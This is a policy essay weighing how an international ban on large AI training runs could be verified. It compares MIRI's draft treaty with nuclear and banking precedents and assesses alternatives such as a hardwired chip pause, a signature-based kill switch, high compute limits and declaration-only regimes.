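The nuclear Protocol and the bank rules both began with similar fears about hidden activity, but the Protocol has barely expanded while the bank rules have spread. Several differences between their rules probably explain this. The last column shows where the MIRI draft treaty would fall.

| | Nuclear Additional Protocol | US bank reporting | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
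| Who can widen the rules | Each government for the main text, the Board for the lists | The Treasury by regulation, Congress by law | An office of the treaty body can redefine restricted research |
| What refusal costs | Diplomatic pressure, and perhaps nuclear supplies | Fines or prosecution | Access to AI chips |
| Who controls the monitors | A Board of 35 governments | One national government | A treaty body that must share all it learns with the United States and China |
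| Who escapes | Mostly the nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the treaty | Banks, government agencies and companies listed on major stock exchanges, for cash reports | No member by right, but the strongest two have special powers |

The nuclear rules stayed the same largely because so many governments could block a change. Cost also mattered, because the IAEA pays for its inspectors out of a limited budget and has to choose which visits are worth making. American banks pay for most of the reporting, so the Treasury has much less reason to ask whether the next million reports are worth the cost.

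Exemptions for the powerful make a rule easier to widen, because those with the most influence don't have to follow it. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only 10 selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, by JAEA's summary, out of more than 1,300 locations where it did field work worldwide. Those states pressed others to accept the Protocol, though it placed little burden on them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison covers only two monitoring systems, which differ in many other ways.

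### An inspectorate for AI

The difficulty of changing the rules was the most effective limit on nuclear inspection powers, but an AI inspectorate could not copy it. The quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, whereas better training methods would soon make an AI treaty out of date if changing its thresholds required every member's consent. Someone must therefore be able to lower the thresholds without unanimous consent, and each reduction would subject more owners of computing hardware to inspection.

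Thresholds can also cover more people without being changed, as the $10,000 line did. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, a cluster at MIRI's registration limit, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $36,000 ten years later. The limit would then apply to small firms and single laboratories. A treaty could avoid some of this growth by requiring a new vote to keep a limit in force, though a vote to raise the limit would be hard to win if new methods had made small clusters more dangerous by then.

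Budget limits would restrain an AI inspectorate less than they restrain the IAEA. An extra nuclear inspection requires paying a trained inspector to travel, but software can read another thousand power meters at almost no cost. If chip owners also had to pay for the sensors and keep the records, the inspectorate would have as little reason to economize as the Treasury has.

The United States and China would have to live under the same rules, which would be the strongest limit on the growth of inspection powers. Each would fear the other's inspectors in its own laboratories, so neither would readily agree to wider access. This makes runaway growth less likely in the parts of a treaty that bind them equally. Their restraint would not protect other countries from rules that place little burden on either of them, such as the draft's controls on ordinary chips sold to non-members or the joint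 veto over chip-making equipment. Premise 6 is most likely to prove true for powers of this kind.

### What a small country could lose

From 1974, countries with little or no nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended the IAEA's right to inspect them and their duty to send it an initial inventory. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. By June 2025, 86 countries had the new version in force and 13 still had the old one. The small countries' duties grew although most of them had done nothing wrong, but each had to consent to the change. The IAEA's main response to the 13 has been to stop certifying their material as peaceful.

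Suppose a small country has one national computing center with 400 H100s, shared by its universities and hospitals. At the speed assumed earlier, the center could reach the level the MIRI draft bans in about 71 days, so inspectors would have good reason to watch it. But it would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 17 hours. Much of the center's model training would therefore need permission and monitoring, even if none of it came near the banned level.

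The country's parliament could still decide whether hospitals may use AI to diagnose patients, what chatbots may say to children and who should own the models its universities build, and inspectors would have no authority over any of that. The risk is that a larger government that received the inspection records might notice that the center was working for a company it had sanctioned, and threaten to hold up the next delivery of chips. It could do this without amending the treaty, much as American agencies found new uses for bank reports that the law already required.

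A small country also could not easily refuse a new inspection rule. Brazil could turn down the nuclear Protocol and keep its reactors, partly because it mined uranium and had its own enrichment technology, but almost no country makes its own AI chips. A government that objected to a new rule could leave the treaty and lose its chip suppliers, or stay and accept the rule. The treaty would still formally require its consent, as in the nuclear case, but the government would have less freedom to withhold it.

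## Ways to keep the ban and reduce the monitoring

Premise 7 is that only broad monitoring would give enough assurance that countries were keeping a ban. But governments that negotiated earlier arms treaties seldom demanded certainty. They usually asked whether they would discover a serious violation in time to respond, and some designs with less monitoring might meet that standard.

### How much cheating an agreement can tolerate

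In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, had to persuade senators that the United States could verify SALT II, a treaty limiting Soviet and American nuclear missiles. He conceded that verification would never be perfect and proposed a standard he called adequate verification, under which the United States had to be able to identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk in time to respond. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, gave the Senate a similar definition for the INF Treaty, and added that the response had to deny the cheater the benefit of the violation. The strategist Fred Iklé had made the underlying point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which argued that the prospect of being caught deters violators only if they expect to suffer for it.

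Nuclear inspectors work to a comparable standard. The objective in the 1972 model agreement is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA puts a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms, so inspectors can miss a few grams and still meet the objective.

For a ban on large training runs, the same reasoning gives the number of hidden chips that other governments could live with:

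tolerable hidden chips = FLOP in a significant violation ÷ (3.5 × 10^19 × days needed to discover it and respond)

*AI Breakout Time* borrows its time standard from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. If discovery and response together take a year, and one H100 performs 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, fewer than about 7,800 hidden H100s could not finish a run of 10^26 FLOP first. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the figure is 78. If discovery and response took only 90 days, the figures would rise to about 32,000 and 320.

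The formula assumes that inspectors eventually find the chips. If they never found a cluster of 1,000 H100s, its owner would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under eight years. The standard is therefore better suited to an agreement meant to last a few years than to a permanent one.

Responding to a violation may be harder than detecting one. In the Cold War, a government that caught its rival building extra missiles could build more of its own. Under an AI ban, a government could restart its own training or cut off the violator's chips, but anyone who thinks a short lead would be decisive will doubt that either would work in time. Daley, in War on the Rocks, wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. That would at least keep them from spending the warning time arguing about whether the breach mattered.

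The warning time also shrinks while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which two leading powers stop improving their AI systems but keep adding computing power. Suppose one of them has hidden 1 percent of the world's AI chips. If the world total doubles and the hidden share stays the same, the hidden chips can finish a given run in half the time, even though the inspectors are doing their job as well as before. Under the paper's assumed costs and benefits, halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation worthwhile for almost 32 months of a planned five-year pause, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. Nobody can measure those payoffs well enough to trust the exact month, but the direction of the result is convincing. A pause that also stopped the growth in training hardware would be easier to keep.

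### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposed such a pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They also summarized it in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen. The pause would last about ten years and work like this:

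1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. Governments find and register the chips that already exist, and check that nobody is using them for large training runs.
3. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which can run existing models quickly but are impractical for training new ones.
4. As the new chips become available, owners give up the old ones.

An inference-only chip restricts some of the operations needed to update a model's weights. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits, so running a different model requires a different chip. Such chips exist, but few customers want them while a better model appears every few months, a drawback that a pause would remove.

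The main advantage of the hardwired pause is that monitoring would become lighter over time, whereas MIRI's registry would have to reach smaller and smaller clusters as training methods improved. A hospital might have to register its old chips in the first year, but after replacing them it would own nothing that could break the ban. Inspectors could then concentrate on chip factories and their suppliers. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors in its chip-printing machines. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. *The Closing Window* mentions one speculative development that could change this, a manufacturing method that doesn't need giant factories.

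Fithian is also optimistic about the years before the old chips disappear. He estimates that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. A cheater would have to hide work on that scale while pretending to use the chips for something else. Businesses also report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim large deductions, so most chips appear in tax records.

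His confidence applies to very large runs. Even at the speed of an H100, 100,000 chips working for five months would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's limit. It also depends on how fast training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a cheater could match Astra with about two chips after ten years. If it fell 1.5-fold a year, the cheater would still need about 1,700. The shortage of training hardware would probably slow research on training methods, but ten years is a long time to rely on that. The three authors say in Mint that the length of the pause depends on the pace of these gains.

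Inference-only chips could also help a cheater a little. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that answers users from inference used as part of training. For example, a model may attempt thousands of problems, and the developer then trains it on the successful attempts. A government with a small hidden stock of old chips could generate the attempts on lawful inference-only chips and save the old ones for updating the weights. Chips that run only approved models would make this harder, because the cheater's improved model would not run on them.

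The hardwired pause would need less monitoring, but it would be a wider ban. A university department that trains small models for biology would break no rule under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but under the hardwired pause it could not replace its chips when they wore out. Under the same proposal, researchers could use training-capable chips in internationally run "scientific preserves" for declared work that others could see. This would allow some of the research to continue, but researchers in the preserves would face more scrutiny than MIRI's draft requires of small clusters.

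Companies that own today's best models would gain if no new ones were built. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Smaller companies already make this complaint about looser proposals for an industry-wide freeze. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimated in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that his institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. He expected that whoever was ahead at the start of a freeze would dominate the market. Bellamy's institute has a stake in the matter, but the complaint is serious for a ten-year pause, because a company six months behind at the start could never catch up by training a better model.

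A cruder rule would need no new chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use all their computing for inference until better measures allow training to resume. Checking for any training at all is simpler than measuring whether a run has passed a limit, but the rule would also stop harmless training runs.

### One switch for all industrial hardware

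In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on favoring defensive technology, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed another way to avoid watching individual owners. He would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would require industrial-scale AI hardware to receive weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working, according to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*.

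Every chip would accept the same signatures, so the three bodies could not keep one company's chips running while shutting down another's. Buterin also suggested having the chips check that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter, so that a secret permission for a favored country would not work. Each chip would only have to receive a message and would never report what it is doing or who owns it.

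In an emergency, the bodies would use the switch to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Windows Central quotes Buterin as saying that a year of emergency effort in that time could easily be worth a hundred years of ordinary work. A critic called the plan naive without military force to back it. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult, and that his was less so because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began, so they would not have to negotiate during a crisis.

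The proposal would restrict computing only during an emergency, so it would not enforce a narrow ban on its own. Even after a 99 percent cut, a company with a million H100s would have the equivalent of 10,000. It could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, or one of 10^26 in under ten months. The cut would also apply to lawful computing, so a hospital that rented chips to read scans would lose nearly all of its capacity.

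It would also need more monitoring than a single switch suggests. Coinspeaker's account of Buterin's plans includes locating and registering AI chips. Both steps make sense because chips without a lock would become far more valuable once the others had slowed down. If one chip in a hundred escaped the lock, then after a 99 percent cut to the rest, the owners of the unlocked chips would have slightly more computing than everyone else combined. Governments would therefore have to check that factories installed the lock, look for older chips without one, and make sure that nobody had disabled it, but they would not have to examine anyone's work.

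The three bodies would have a lot of power. If all three signatures were required, any one body could threaten to shut down the world's data centers unless it got its way. If two were enough, two bodies could overrule the third. Because the switch affects everyone, its holders would be reluctant to use it in a petty dispute. They might also hesitate too long in a real emergency, when each week of delay would save cloud companies a lot of money.

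### A high limit with known gaps

A more conventional way to reduce monitoring is to raise the limit to, say, 10^26 FLOP, which for a few years would exempt all but the largest owners of computing clusters. The drafters would calculate how long cheating on a smaller cluster would take and accept that it could go undetected.

In *Is a pause enforceable*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten ask whether every ban of this kind has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. If so, a ban set well above that point could be enforceable even though one set below it would fail. The more useful question is then how large a run must be before a ban on it can be enforced, rather than whether a ban can be enforced at all.

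With so few sites, inspectors could examine each one closely. They could even work inside the companies, which *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* calls Whole-Lab Inspection. Employees of those few companies would lose a lot of privacy, but the treaty would barely affect universities and hospitals. Many people who oppose broad surveillance might prefer this, though the companies and their governments would object to such close inspection.

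A limit on training weakens as better training methods let people build stronger models below it. Even if training methods stopped improving, developers could still get more ability out of a finished model by using more computing each time someone runs it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to do this, such as having the model reason at length or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten, and a computer can check the answers. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 90 percent at 22 attempts. A developer could therefore train below the limit and make up part of the difference afterwards, which a limit on training would not restrict. *Beyond Training* calls this use of extra computing the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier today. That seems too strong, because extra attempts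 help most when answers are easy to check and not at all when the model never succeeds.

*AI Breakout Time* argues that a high limit also leaves less time to respond to cheating. Current models already help researchers develop the next ones, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous model would take less time than going from 60 to 80. If so, a cheater who starts from a more capable lawful model would reach the dangerous level sooner, though the size of this effect is unknown. A high limit also means that inspectors watch fewer sites, which makes them more likely to miss the start of the cheating.

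Drafters could avoid part of the difficulty by limiting ability directly. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

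perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki did not name a starting limit.

A perplexity limit would last longer than a limit on training FLOP, but it would not be easier to check. An algorithm that halved the computing needed for training would not let anyone cross the perplexity limit unnoticed, provided that inspectors could test the finished model. They would have to run the model itself on agreed texts, which is more intrusive than counting FLOP, and a developer might show them a weaker version. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of danger, since developers can make a model much better at writing software without making it much better at predicting ordinary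 text.

### Declaring large runs without limiting them

Daley's reference case drops the limit on size, so the only breach is a large run that its owner has not declared in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly governed office would compare selected reports with lists of chips and ask for managed access if they did not match.

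European governments once used a similar arrangement for armies. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, 35 states from both Cold War blocs and outside them promised to announce military exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead, and to invite observers to those of 17,000 or more. They did not have to make their exercises smaller. These rules were meant to help governments distinguish a large exercise from the start of an invasion. Each state also agreed to accept up to three inspections a year if others had doubts.

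For AI, this would impose very little on lawful work. Companies could train whatever they liked, and the warning might keep a false rumor about one government from rushing the other into a dangerous run. Daley thinks the arrangement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last. If a large enough lead would be permanent, the country in front has a strong reason to refuse, because a warning would help its rival catch up. He also says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

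Removing the limit barely reduces monitoring, though. Inspectors still have to find undeclared runs, so the parties need the same chip lists and checks on use as they would for a ban at the same threshold. The checks may need to be more detailed, because large runs continue and their owners have reason to hide the schedules. A warning agreement also does not stop a dangerous run that its owner has declared, which is the main problem for supporters of a ban.

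One country could also act alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A slower American industry would give them less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could restrict its own companies' computing without necessarily losing its lead, and so might not need an agreement with China first. American inspectors would then examine American companies, overseen by American courts, and no rival government would see the results. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, estimating that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months. Even if the article is right, its argument supports a temporary slowdown in one country and would not limit Chinese progress.

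### Limits on the inspectors

Governments could also leave the ban as it is and write the limits on monitoring into the law. They have four main tools.

The treaty could fix the list of questions inspectors may ask, such as whether the registered chips are present and whether any run at the site has passed the limit. Adding a question would require every member's consent. Because an AI treaty has to change its numbers often, a smaller body could still lower the limit as training methods improved. A 400-chip national center might then come under inspection sooner than its owners expected, but the inspectors could not start asking who its customers were.

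*Deletion.* Inspectors would destroy raw records after a set time so that a rival could not later study them with better AI. But a violation may be discovered only after the records are gone. If inspectors erase power readings after 30 days and a whistleblower comes forward after 60, the readings that could have supported the accusation no longer exist. Keeping only the final result of each check would help show which sites had passed, but not whether an operator had fooled the inspectors.

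*Outside review.* A court or independent panel would read the inspectors' records of what they had looked at and could overrule the inspectors. It should not wait for complaints, because inventors rarely complained about American secrecy orders. Checking a random sample of inspections each year would mean that review did not depend on small owners having lawyers.

Inspection powers could have expiry dates, so that they would end unless governments voted to renew them. This would force a debate but would not guarantee that the powers shrink. In the United States, Congress let Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect telephone records in bulk, lapse in March 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on a renewal. But Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and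 the 2024 renewal also widened the group of companies that had to help.

An end date can also weaken the ban. The hardwired pause proposal describes its agreement as a repeated game, in which the value of future cooperation discourages cheating now. If both sides know that inspections will stop on a certain day, that value disappears as the day approaches, and a government might prepare a large training run to start once inspections end. The drafters could reduce this danger by letting the most intrusive powers expire while the chip registry continued.

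None of these rules can bind an intelligence agency. If an inspector secretly copies a file for his own government, that government keeps its copy even after the official one is gone. Legal limits are most useful against the ordinary growth of an inspectorate whose officials act openly and believe they are following the rules. To guard against espionage, an operator needs a technical barrier, such as a sealed room that lets out only a yes or no answer.

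### Paying for research before choosing a design

Most of these designs would need hardware or methods that governments could start developing now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues working with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, includes verification among seven areas for action. They want the United States to speed up technology that would let governments that distrust each other make agreements. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harm, but argue that without preparation, slowing it will not be an option.

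They judge every measure by tests that bear directly on the surveillance objection. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared danger never arrives. It should not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage or create an apparatus that people are likely to misuse. Research on power meters or sealed rooms does well on these tests because it commits nobody to using either. The hardwired pause would fail the cost test if the danger turned out to be small.

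The full report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) also recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The money would go to understanding and responding to automated AI research generally, so only part of it might help with verification.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a domestic system that could provide experience with inspection sooner. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he called for a federal law requiring audits by government agencies or licensed independent organizations, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Outside assessors would also work inside companies with the same access as employees and judge whether each company was following its safety rules, a much broader question than whether a training run was too large. Their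 work could show where secrets are hardest to protect, but a treaty that copied this arrangement would give inspectors more access than a narrow ban needs.

### The designs next to MIRI's draft

The ratings below are judgments, because no government has tried any of these designs.

| Design | Assurance | Coverage | Depth | Cost to lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | High against runs above 10^24 FLOP if inspectors find nearly all chips | Owners of more than 16 H100s, chip makers, some researchers | High, including interviews | Moderate for computing, high for research |
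| Hardwired pause | High against frontier-scale runs once the old chips are gone, lower before that | Wide at first, later mostly factories | Moderate at first, later low outside factories | High, since new training hardware disappears outside the preserves |
| All-or-nothing switch | Good for a general slowdown if the locks hold, poor against a single run | Factories, plus a search for chips without locks | Very low | None until someone uses it, then almost total |
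| High limit | Good against the largest runs for a few years, then falling | Dozens to hundreds of large sites | Moderate, or very high with Whole-Lab Inspection | Low |
| Declaration only | Gives warning but stops no declared run | About the same as a ban at the same threshold | Moderate, and reveals the timing of large runs | Very low |
| Legal limits on inspectors | Close to that of the design they accompany, lower if inspectors delete evidence early | Unchanged | Lower on paper, if governments obey | Slightly lower |

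The hardwired pause and the switch require monitoring fewer people than MIRI's draft, but only because they block lawful computing. Critics who care mainly about privacy may accept this, but those who care about freedom to use computers will not. The high limit is the only design in the table that both forbids little and requires monitoring few owners, and it does so by leaving smaller violations unpoliced.

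Premise 7 is therefore false if a significant breach means a run of 10^26 FLOP and the agreement has to last only a few years. A treaty could combine a high limit, a registry of large clusters and strict rules on what inspectors may ask and keep. Its members would know roughly how many chips could escape notice and how long those chips would need to complete a banned run. The premise is much closer to true if governments want to prevent every run of 10^24 FLOP for decades. At that limit, guaranteeing a year's warning would require that no one hide more than about 78 H100s, which would fit in ten ordinary servers. That number would fall as training methods improved.
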